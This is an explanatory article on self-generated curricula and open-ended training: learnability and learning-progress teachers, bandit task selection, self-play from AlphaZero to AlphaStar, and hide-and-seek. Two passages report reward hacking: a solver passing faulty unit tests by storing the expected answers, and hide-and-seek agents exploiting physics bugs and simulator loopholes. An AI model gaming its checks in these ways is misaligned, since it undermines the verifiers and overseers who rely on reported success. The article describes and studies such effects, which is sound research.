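# Self-generated curricula and open-ended training environments for learning agents

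## What a self-generated curriculum is, and the parts of the training loop

A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that the training process produces and changes as the learner improves. The learner is a program that might steer a simulated car, play Go or write computer code. Ordinarily, a person decides beforehand what such a program will practise on. With a self-generated curriculum, people write a simulator or a problem format and a rule for choosing tasks, and the computer generates the particular tasks during training. For example, a Go program can practise against itself, and a second program can draw mazes for a maze-running agent. Language models now write programming problems and train on their own attempts to solve them.

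Self-generated curricula are appealing partly because they save researchers labour. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) compares building training environments to designing video games, and uses the term "problem problem" for the fact that researchers cannot keep making enough interesting tasks by hand. Self-generated curricula also supply new tasks, without which learning stops. An agent that has mastered every simulated environment it was given has nothing more to learn from them, as Jiang (2023) observed in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, and it may have overfitted to them so much that it fails elsewhere.

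### Reinforcement learning in one small maze

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. A simple example is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid, with walls on some squares, a start in one corner and a goal in the opposite corner. The agent is the program that moves through the maze. At each step it receives an observation, such as the contents of the neighbouring squares, and takes one of four actions: up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's numerical weights. One attempt at the maze is an episode, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps.

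The simulator also gives the agent a numerical reward at each step, which is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Rewards are usually discounted for delay, so a reward after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets a return of about 0.82, and one that takes 60 steps gets about 0.55. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely.

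This only works if returns differ between episodes. A beginner moving at random through a winding maze may never reach the goal, in which case every episode scores 0 and the algorithm has no basis for favoring one action over another. An expert on an empty grid gets the same high return every time, so it has nothing to learn from either. The agent can learn from mazes between these extremes, and which mazes those are changes as it improves.

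### Levels, task spaces and random practice

A single maze layout is called a level, a term Jiang took from research on computer games. The task space is the set of all levels the generator could produce. Even this toy example has a large task space, because each of its 98 squares can be wall or floor, which gives 2^98 layouts, or about 3 × 10^29. Many of these have no route to the goal.

An agent will practise on only a small fraction of the possible mazes, so the useful test is how well it handles mazes it has never seen. Researchers keep some levels out of training (held-out levels) and test the finished agent on them. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on those levels. For example, one of Jiang's experiments tested car-racing agents zero-shot on icy versions of Formula 1 tracks.

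The simplest way to train for such a test is domain randomisation, which draws every training level at random from the task space. It takes little compute and is the baseline that more complex methods have to beat. Jiang objected that someone still has to choose the probabilities for the random draw, and does so more or less arbitrarily. He also argued that as the task space grows, levels that would teach the agent something can become so rare that a random draw hardly ever finds them. In his car-racing simulator, random drawing produced tracks of average complexity with few sharp turns. When a selection rule kept only the most challenging tracks from the same generator, they looked much more like circuits designed by people.

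A curriculum replaces randomly drawn tasks with a sequence chosen to help the learner. A person can write one by hand, for example by starting with an open grid and adding walls. In automatic curriculum learning, a program chooses the sequence and fits the tasks to the learner's current ability. Portelas, Colas and colleagues surveyed such methods in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Deep RL*, including ones that control the range of random variation in a simulator, the order of a robot's tasks, or the succession of opponents in a game.

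### Autocurricula and open-endedness

The word "autocurriculum" comes from Leibo and colleagues and originally meant the sequence of challenges that learners in a group create for one another by adapting. Their example starts with a solitaire game on a 19 × 19 board, in which one player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player discovers that the best plan is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go. Each player's improvement then makes the other's old strategy stop working, which creates a new problem to solve. The learners therefore explore new behaviour without any special instruction to do so.

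Jiang used the word more broadly, for any curriculum that the training process generates as it runs, and pictured it as a path through the task space. In his usual case, a teacher program chooses or builds levels for a single agent, the student. He analysed teacher and student as two players in a competitive game, which brings his sense of the word closer to Leibo's.

Neither sense promises that the path leads anywhere. Two players of rock-paper-scissors can chase each other round the same three strategies forever, and a student in a finite task space may simply finish it. For a process that keeps going somewhere, researchers use another word, open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defined it relative to an observer: a system is open-ended if the things it produces keep being new to that observer and the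 observer can still learn from them. (They also gave the definition a mathematical form.)

A system is open-ended for an observer only if its output is both new to the observer and something the observer can learn from. Suppose the system designs aircraft. A mouse finds every design new but can't learn from any of them. An engineering student finds them new and learns from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands every design and is surprised by none, so the system isn't open-ended for the alien. A television showing random static isn't open-ended either, because a viewer soon learns how often each shade appears and then sees nothing new. If somebody keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the novelty returns, but the viewer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one and so has nothing to learn.

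Even a very large task space may produce novelty for only a limited time. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept acquiring abilities that would surprise a human observer, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

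### The five parts of the loop

Training on a self-generated curriculum is a loop. A generator produces levels from the task space, a signal selects the ones worth practising, the student attempts them, a verifier checks which attempts succeeded, and an update changes the student. The student's new results then change the signal, and often the generator, for the next round.

People fix the task space when they write the simulator. For the maze, they choose the size of the grid, the four moves, what a wall does and what earns a reward. Training can't produce a locked door if the code has no doors. Jiang suggested a wider space, made up of all decision problems that someone could write as programs. A language model trained on enough code might approximate this space, but he left open how to build it.

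The generator turns the space into actual levels. It can be a random sampler, a neural network that lays out walls, or a routine that makes small edits to old levels. In a two-player game, the opponent acts as the generator, since any change in how it plays changes the problem for the learner. A person chooses the kind of generator and its starting material, and the generator then determines which levels come out. The starting material can matter a good deal. In *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026), a language model writes its own formally checkable programming problems, but it begins from seed problems that people supplied.

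The signal is a number used to rank levels by how much the student could gain from them. A person writes the formula, and the program computes the values. In one of Jiang's methods, the number is roughly the size of the error in the agent's recent predictions of its own return. No such formula measures learning directly, and a generator can produce levels that score highly without teaching the student much. Jiang reported that a teacher program rewarded for the score gap between two students often drew simple car-racing tracks that happened to suit one of them.

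People choose the verifier, which then runs many times without human review. In the maze, verification is trivial because the simulator only checks whether the agent is standing on the goal. Verification is the hard part when programs write programs. The usual check is a handful of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A program that stores the right answers for those inputs would pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes how this affects training when one model (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) solves them. The solver can exploit a faulty verifier, which then distorts the curriculum because the proposer sets the difficulty by the solver's apparent success. The paper's remedy is to have the proposer write formal specifications, which define mathematically every permitted input and the required behaviour,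 so that a proof-checking program can test the solution against them.

The last part of the loop is the update, in which the learning algorithm changes the student's weights. People choose the algorithm, the kind of network and the rule for which attempts count as training data. For example, one of Jiang's methods uses new levels only for scoring and trains the student only on levels replayed from a stored collection. Training then sets the weights, which hold what the student has learned. In Yang's system, the same model writes and solves the problems, so training it in one role also changes how it performs the other.

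The division of labour looks like this in four typical cases. AlphaZero, in the second column, is DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go.

| Part | Hand-written curriculum | AlphaZero-style self-play | Maze teacher | Language model that writes its own problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task space | People write the simulator | People supply the rules of the game | People set the grid, the objects and the reward | People set the problem format |
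| Generator | People design each level | The machine plays its own opponent | The machine places the walls | The machine writes the problems, sometimes from human seeds |
| Signal | People fix the order | None needed: the opponent improves with the player | People write the formula; the machine computes it | People write the formula; the machine measures the solver's success |
| Verifier | Simulator | Rules of the game | Simulator | Proof checker, tests or another model |
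| Update | The machine adjusts the agent | The machine learns from its own games | The machine adjusts the student, and often the teacher | The machine adjusts the solver, and often the proposer |

From left to right, control of the generator shifts away from people, but people still control the task space in all four. The verifier is harder to classify. When another language model is the judge, people have chosen that model, but nobody has written down the standard it applies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, points out that the judge's own competence limits how useful such a reward is.

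### Where the idea came from

Turing (1950) proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. The teacher would be a person and would not rely only on rewards and punishments, because a pupil with no other source of information can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments it gets. The same limit applies to the maze. Turing had taught a few things to a machine this way, though he called his teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the pupil. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person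 who wrote it. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without their weights. Hughes and colleagues cite this paper as the source of self-play.

The idea of aiming just past a learner's present ability appeared earlier in psychology. In the 1930s Vygotsky described two children who both tested at a mental age of seven. With leading questions and demonstrations, one could solve problems two years above that level and the other only six months above it. He called the difference between what a child can do alone and what it can do with help the zone of proximal development, and held that good teaching runs ahead of development. An automatic curriculum resembles this only in part, because Vygotsky's zone depends on an adult who helps, while a maze teacher typically picks the maze and then leaves the student to solve it alone.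 In the same text he reviewed experiments by Thorndike and others in which practice at one task did surprisingly little for performance at another, even a similar one. A long curriculum might likewise fail to produce a general agent.

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program, modeled on infants at play, that invents its own tasks without a teacher. It searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a modification of the current problem solver. It accepts a pair only if the old solver fails the task, the modified solver succeeds, and the modified solver can still do everything learned before. The program tries pairs roughly in order of how short their descriptions are and how quickly it can check them, and accepts the first that passes. Very simple tasks pass at first, such as copying an input to the output, but they no longer qualify once the solver can do them. The new task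 may also be to solve an old one with less time or memory. Much of the computing time may go into checking that the solver has forgotten nothing.

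## How a learner or teacher decides which task to practise next

Most tasks drawn at random teach a learner very little, because it can already solve them or has no chance of solving them. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) measured agents' success rates while training them on random levels. The median success rate on a level was 0.99, but the mean was only 0.69. So the agents solved most levels nearly every time, failed roughly three in ten nearly every time, and had mixed results on very few.

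Choosing tasks at random wastes more practice when tasks build on one another. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, considered a chain of N tasks in which mastering one makes only the next one learnable. A random draw picks the learnable task once in N attempts on average, so a training batch has to be at least N times larger to include it as often as a batch of that task alone would, and the other attempts add noise. Random choice also wastes practice when most tasks are impossible. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated point that could reach only about 0.023% of a six-dimensional space. It learned poorly when goals were drawn uniformly from the whole space, because nearly all of them were out of reach.

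### Tasks of middling difficulty

An obvious remedy is to practise tasks that the learner solves sometimes but not always. Florensa and colleagues built a system called GoalGAN on this rule. Its tasks are positions that a simulated robot has to reach, and it aims for the set

{ g : 0.1 ≤ p(g) ≤ 0.9 }

where p(g) is the robot's success rate on goal g in the previous round. Checking every position would take far too long, so they trained two neural networks to find suitable ones. The discriminator learns to tell goals inside the range from goals outside it. The generator turns random numbers into new goals and learns to produce ones that the discriminator accepts. In each round two thirds of the robot's goals come from the generator and one third are old goals, which it practises so as not to forget them.

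In a U-shaped maze, the generated goals moved along the corridor as a four-legged robot improved, and the robot learned faster than it did with uniformly drawn goals. Only about 20% of the generated goals fell inside the target range at any time. Any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave about the same result.

GoalGAN's range treats a success rate of 0.11 the same as one of 0.5. A graded alternative is learnability, defined as

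learnability = p(1 − p)

The score p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability of succeeding at a task, is 0 when the student always fails or always succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues explain it as a rough expected gain, because p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. It is also the variance of the result when success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

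The case for avoiding tasks with zero learnability is solid, because the training algorithm can't learn from attempts that all get the same score, as in the maze. The case for preferring a learnability of 0.25 to, say, 0.15 is weaker. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which applies the measure to language models practising reasoning questions, notes that the highest learnability is proven to give the largest improvement only for one classic algorithm in a very simplified setting. *LearnAlign* (2025) cites a theoretical argument from other work that the variance of the reward sets a minimum for how far the current model is from the best one.

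Rutherford and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm, Sampling for Learnability. It tests the current agent on thousands of random levels (5,000 in their robot experiments), keeps the 100 or so with the highest learnability, trains on them for 50 updates, and repeats. The levels it kept had a mean learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for random levels. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also uses learnability as a diagnostic, computing it on either a teacher's stored levels or a random stream.

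Researchers compared Sampling for Learnability with random levels and with other teachers in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot crosses an 11-metre-square map using laser range readings. Each method got ten training runs, and Sampling for Learnability got fewer updates to make up for the time it spent testing levels. On 10,000 new, solvable maps, all the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did clearly better when each agent was judged on the maps where it did worst.

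A teacher also has to estimate p before it can use the formula. If the true success rate is 0.05 and the student makes ten attempts, there is a 60% chance that it fails all ten, and the estimated learnability is then 0. With very large collections of questions, even ten attempts at each one may take too much compute, so a second network has to predict difficulty from the question itself. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes how such predictions can go wrong. Suppose the network can't distinguish a group of questions that the student always solves from a group that it never solves. The best prediction for any of them is a success rate of 0.5, which looks ideal, although the student would learn nothing from either group. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its selector to predict how much the scores vary among repeated attempts at the same question, ideally √(p(1 − p)), which is zero for both groups.

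### Learning progress and the coin flip

A student might have four tasks. It now solves the first three 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, and it is improving at all three. The fourth task is to guess the result of a coin flip, so the student's success rate on it will stay at 50% however long it practises.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
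| Hard | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.03 |
| Half-learned | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.01 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

A teacher that chooses tasks by learnability will give the coin flip as much practice as the half-learned task, and more once the student improves on the half-learned task. GoalGAN's range has the same flaw because it contains exactly these two tasks. Predicting how much scores vary doesn't help, because scores on a coin flip vary as much as scores on any pass-or-fail task can. Florensa and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that an agent can learn to reach any reachable goal reliably, and Rutherford and colleagues restricted their method to tasks without chance events.

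Chance is harder to exclude in more complex environments. Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example from the video game Minecraft, where a player can collect jungle planks only after starting in a jungle. If 20% of episodes start there, even a perfect player succeeds only 20% of the time. The task's learnability then stays at 0.16, more than three times that of the hard task in the table.

Learning progress gets round this by measuring change:

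learning progress = |p(now) − p(earlier)|

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues credit Oudeyer and Kaplan with the idea of practising most where progress is fastest. They trace the use of progress as a reward to Schmidhuber in 1991. In the table, the coin flip scores 0 and the half-learned task comes first.

However, a teacher can only estimate these true values from samples. Suppose it estimates each success rate from 20 attempts. Two estimates for the coin flip will differ by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the half-learned task's real gain of 0.10. With 500 attempts per estimate, the average difference drops to 0.025, but the student has to guess 1,000 coin flips. Waiting longer between the two estimates allows more real progress to build up, but makes the result more outdated.

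Kanitscheider and colleagues reduced the noise in the progress estimate by using the whole history of results. They kept a moving average of the success rate, p_fast, and smoothed it again to get p_slow, which changes more slowly. They measured progress as |p_fast − p_slow|. This estimate lags behind the student's actual progress, so they gave extra weight to changes at low success rates, where a student is just beginning to learn a task.

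### Teacher-student curriculum learning

A teacher still has to turn these estimates into a choice. If it only ever picks the task with the most progress, it will never find out that another task has become learnable. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"): a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide his plays between the one that has paid best and the ones he knows less about. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) treats each task as one arm of such a machine. So do Matiisen and colleagues, whose teacher receives only the student's scores. In its simplest form their algorithm has four steps:

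1. The student trains on task a for a while and gets a score x.
2. The teacher computes the payoff r = x − x′, where x′ is the score from the last time the student practised that task.
3. It updates a running average of the task's payoffs: Q(a) ← αr + (1 − α)Q(a), where α sets how quickly old payoffs fade.
4. It converts the averages into probabilities, with P(a) proportional to e^(|Q(a)|/τ), and draws the next task from them.

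The temperature τ controls how strongly the teacher favours the leading task. If the four averages equal the learning progress in the table and τ is 0.03, the hard task gets 8% of the practice, the half-learned task 85%, the nearly mastered one 4% and the coin flip 3%. As the student masters the half-learned task, its score there changes less, and practice shifts to whatever is improving. Because step 4 takes the absolute value, a falling score also counts as change, so the teacher sends the student back to tasks it is forgetting.

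Matiisen and colleagues tried several versions of the teacher. One fits a line to each task's recent scores and uses the slope as the teacher's reward. In one experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, with the number of digits setting the difficulty, and their teachers beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. In another, an agent had to cross four Minecraft rooms separated by lava and walls. An agent that trained only on this final maze made no progress, and one that trained on an even mix of easier and harder mazes improved slowly. The teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned curriculum, so its main advantage is that it needed no hand-tuning. Each result comes from three runs.

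This algorithm needs a list of separate tasks. Many simulators instead have continuous settings, such as the shape of the ground under a two-legged walker, and an agent may never see the same setting twice. ALP-GMM, from *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019), handles this case. It starts with random settings and records the student's reward on each. To compute progress on a new setting, it compares the reward with an older one, which can be the reward on the nearest earlier setting, as *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes for a closely related algorithm. ALP-GMM then fits bell-shaped clusters to the recent settings and their progress values, picks a cluster with probability proportional to its average progress, and draws the next setting from it. A fixed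 share of settings remains random, so the teacher can detect progress in regions it has rarely sampled.

### Novelty and interestingness

An agent can't show progress on a task it has never completed. Novelty signals address this by rewarding whatever is unfamiliar. One common form gives a bonus proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a situation. Kanitscheider and colleagues used another form in Minecraft, where the agent had to fetch one of 107 items on request. In addition to the reward for the requested item, the agent got a bonus of 0.5^N for the Nth copy of any item it collected in an episode, requested or not.

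Their results separate the effects of novelty and task choice. They counted an item as learned if the agent fetched it in more than 5% of attempts. With random requests and no novelty bonus, the agent learned 17 items. Adding the bonus raised this to 43, and restricting it to items the agent couldn't yet fetch reliably raised it to about 70. Choosing requests by learning progress as well raised it to 82. Most of the improvement therefore came from the bonus, and the curriculum should be judged by the increase from about 70 to 82. They ran each version only once because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they say that runs varied little.

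With a teacher that counted only improvements, the agent reached 79 items but kept forgetting how to get many of them. For example, when the agent got better at finding saplings, the teacher sent it to the surface more often. This improved its other surface skills, so the teacher gave it even more practice there, and meanwhile the agent forgot how to mine.

Neither novelty nor learning progress distinguishes a useful new skill from a trivial variation. An agent can go on finding new ways to arrange the cutlery, and get better at each of them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, argue that hand-written formulas for novelty invite this, since an agent can satisfy them with tasks that differ only superficially. They asked a language model instead. It receives a list of the tasks that the agent already does well and judges which of the remaining tasks a person would find interesting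 to learn next. The sampling weight is then

weight = (weight from learning progress) × m

where m is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

OMNI tests its method of choosing tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. Over ten runs, the median agent learned 4 tasks with random sampling, 55 with learning progress and 82 with OMNI, where learning a task meant succeeding at least 20% of the time. Of the 15 interesting tasks, the agents learned 3, 9 and 14 respectively. Replacing the language model's judgements of which tasks were interesting with correct labels made almost no difference.

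However, Zhang and colleagues designed this task set to be difficult for the alternative methods. Random sampling spent about nine tenths of its attempts on impossible tasks. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, which a language model can recognise from their names. OMNI also outperformed the alternatives when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same task in different words. In all these cases, the researchers knew beforehand which tasks were boring. They didn't test whether OMNI can judge which of two unfamiliar skills will be useful later, which is a harder problem.

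### When random sampling is good enough

Kanitscheider and colleagues note that a curriculum helps only if mastering one task makes another easier to learn. It helps less when random sampling already produces many useful tasks. In the addition experiments, Matiisen and colleagues also let the lengths of the two numbers vary separately. The network learned this version faster, their teachers had difficulty outperforming a hand-made curriculum, and they called uniform sampling "surprisingly efficient". Rutherford and colleagues likewise found that random mazes worked about as well as any teacher's choices when they tested agents on mazes with at most half the usual number of walls.

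Random sampling has also done well on harder problems. When four robots shared a JaxNav map, the established teachers, which select levels by estimated regret (the gap between the best possible return and the student's), did no better than random sampling, although Sampling for Learnability did better. Jiang tested teacher-student curriculum learning on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and measured the gap between an agent's scores on its training levels and on new ones. Compared with uniform sampling, the teacher significantly narrowed the gap in only 2 of the 16 games and widened it in some others. The teacher is rewarded for the student's improvement on the levels it practises, which need not carry over to new levels.

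Random choice may be most useful at the start of training. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) links each level to slightly harder versions of itself, such as the same maze with another obstacle. The method first sends the student along random paths through these links, moving it to the next level when its average return passes a threshold and dropping a path after too many unsuccessful tries. After a set number of paths have ended, it then concentrates on levels with high estimated regret. Early in training almost every level has high regret, so the estimate does little to show which levels matter, and a teacher that relied on it would choose many similar levels and leave most of the space unexplored.

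## Self-play: opponents that improve with the learner

A teacher program has to estimate how difficult each task is for the student. In a two-player game, the student can get suitable tasks without any estimate by playing a copy of itself. If the game favours neither side, each copy wins half of the games that aren't drawn. Learnability is highest at this success rate, and the rate stays at half because the opponent improves whenever the student does.

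### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best-known examples are two DeepMind programs from 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe giving AlphaZero the rules of each game, which determine the legal moves and the winner, but no human games or advice about which positions are good. They also chose the neural network and the search method, and used the same settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration.

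The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a number v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). It starts with random weights. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations from the current position. The search favours moves with a high p, a high v and few earlier visits. The share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of move probabilities, π.
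2. The program draws a move from π. The same network then searches and moves for the other side, and so on until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

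Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins and devotes 60% of its visits to it. Training moves the network's probability towards 60%, and the next search starts from the better estimate. The opponent is the same network, so it improves by the same amount, and the sacrifice won't work as easily in later games.

AlphaZero overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two hours of training and the chess program Stockfish in four hours. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In matches of 100 games, the finished program lost none to Stockfish and beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

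*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. Only the training method is general, though. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network can't play Go. DeepMind's later MuZero (2020) extended this work to Atari games and planned with a learned model of the game.

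### How an agent can keep winning without improving

AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the best one so far and kept it only if it won by a 55% margin. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network. But even a perfect record against earlier versions proves progress only if the game is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as

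u(A, B) > 0 and u(B, C) > 0 imply u(A, C) > 0

where u(A, B) is A's average payoff against B. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain that self-play produces stronger and stronger agents if a game is roughly transitive. If it isn't, it is unclear whom the agents should be getting stronger against.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard counterexample to the idea that an agent improves whenever it learns to beat its previous version. Suppose the first version always plays rock, and each new version learns to beat the last one. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock. A chart of these matches would show each new version winning 100% of its games against its predecessor. Yet version 100 always plays rock, just like version 1, and loses every game to anyone who plays paper.

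### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, makes one change. Each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier versions, that is, an opponent who picks one of them at random for every game. In the notation of *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), slightly simplified, the next strategy is

x(t+1) = best response to (y(1) + … + y(t)) / t

where y(1) to y(t) are the opponent's strategies so far. In self-play these are the agent's own earlier versions. The table compares the two rules in rock-paper-scissors (when two moves are equally good, the second agent switches to the new one).

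| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the last version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Beat the average so far | Rock | Paper | Paper | Scissors | Scissors | Scissors | Rock | Rock | Rock |

The second agent also cycles through rock, paper and scissors, but its final strategy is a mixture of all its versions rather than the latest one. After 99 versions, the mixture contains 34 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, an opponent who knew these proportions could gain only about 0.01 points per game.

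Mixing the first agent's versions would work here too, but only because the three moves are interchangeable. If rock's win over scissors counted double, the safe mixture would be one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The first agent would still play each move a third of the time, and an opponent could gain a third of a point per game by always playing rock. Fictitious play would approach the safe mixture, as Robinson proved in 1951 that it does in any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

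The proof doesn't guarantee speed, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially. Exact best responses are also infeasible to compute in large games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes a workable version, in which reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response and supervised learning (training on recorded examples) approximates the average strategy.

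### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

A cruder remedy is to mix some old opponents into ordinary self-play. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2, a five-against-five video game in which each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. Beyond supplying the rules, people wrote a reward that counted things like collecting resources as well as winning, scripted the order in which characters bought items, and limited the program to 17 of the game's 117 characters.

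In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, partly to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99% excluding the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Its 42 losses were to 29 different teams.

StarCraft II, a strategy game with three playable races, needed more than this. Self-play alone had not produced strong agents there, as *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) recounts. For AlphaStar (2019), DeepMind therefore built a league of agents with different jobs. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three roles:

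- The main agent plays against itself and everyone else in the league.
- The main exploiter plays only against present and past versions of the main agent, to find their weaknesses.
- The league exploiter plays against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members share.

An exploiter only needs a strategy that works against its target, not all-round skill, and the main agent then has to learn to counter that strategy. The league also chooses opponents by how often they beat the agent being trained, whereas plain fictitious play would weight them all equally. AlphaStar's main agents reached grandmaster rank with this training, though they did not start from scratch, because DeepMind had first trained the agents to imitate human games.

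Exploiters also take a lot of compute to train. AlphaStar's exploiters periodically restarted from the model trained on human games and quickly caught up with the main agent. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league and found that one cycle of restarting and catching up took more than ten days. Shorter cycles produced exploiters too weak to keep up with the main agent, and the gap widened as training went on.

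### Hide-and-seek

The skills an agent learns from a board game are of little use outside it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition could teach skills with physical objects. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated space with walls, where they could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

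The teams went through six strategies, each an answer to the one before:

| Episodes so far | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the walls and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
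| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers expected the fourth strategy to be the last. However, a seeker could use the locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter by grabbing it and pushing. This surfing was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. Hiders also ran out of the play area using boxes as shields, and agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics. To the learner, such a loophole is no different from a legitimate tactic, because both raise the reward.

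The sequence also depended on the design of the environment. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation between episodes, fewer of the strategies appeared. They thought the game as built would probably not produce a seventh strategy.

To measure what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same objects and controls, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained on a novelty bonus. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at counting objects that had gone behind a wall. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as the agents that started from scratch but took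 slightly longer.

The shelter result is the most informative because hiders had already been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills were too entangled with the original game for further training to reuse easily, and that the gains in other tasks came from reusing its representation of the scene. Most of these comparisons rest on only three training runs, so small differences may mean little, but a skill that looks general on video may still be hard to use for other tasks.

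### Asymmetric self-play

Self-play can also teach a single agent that has no game to win. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that gives one simulated body two controllers, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob starts from that state and has to undo what Alice did. Alice sets each task by carrying it out, so a repeat task is always possible, at least in a deterministic environment, but a reverse task is possible only if her actions can be undone.
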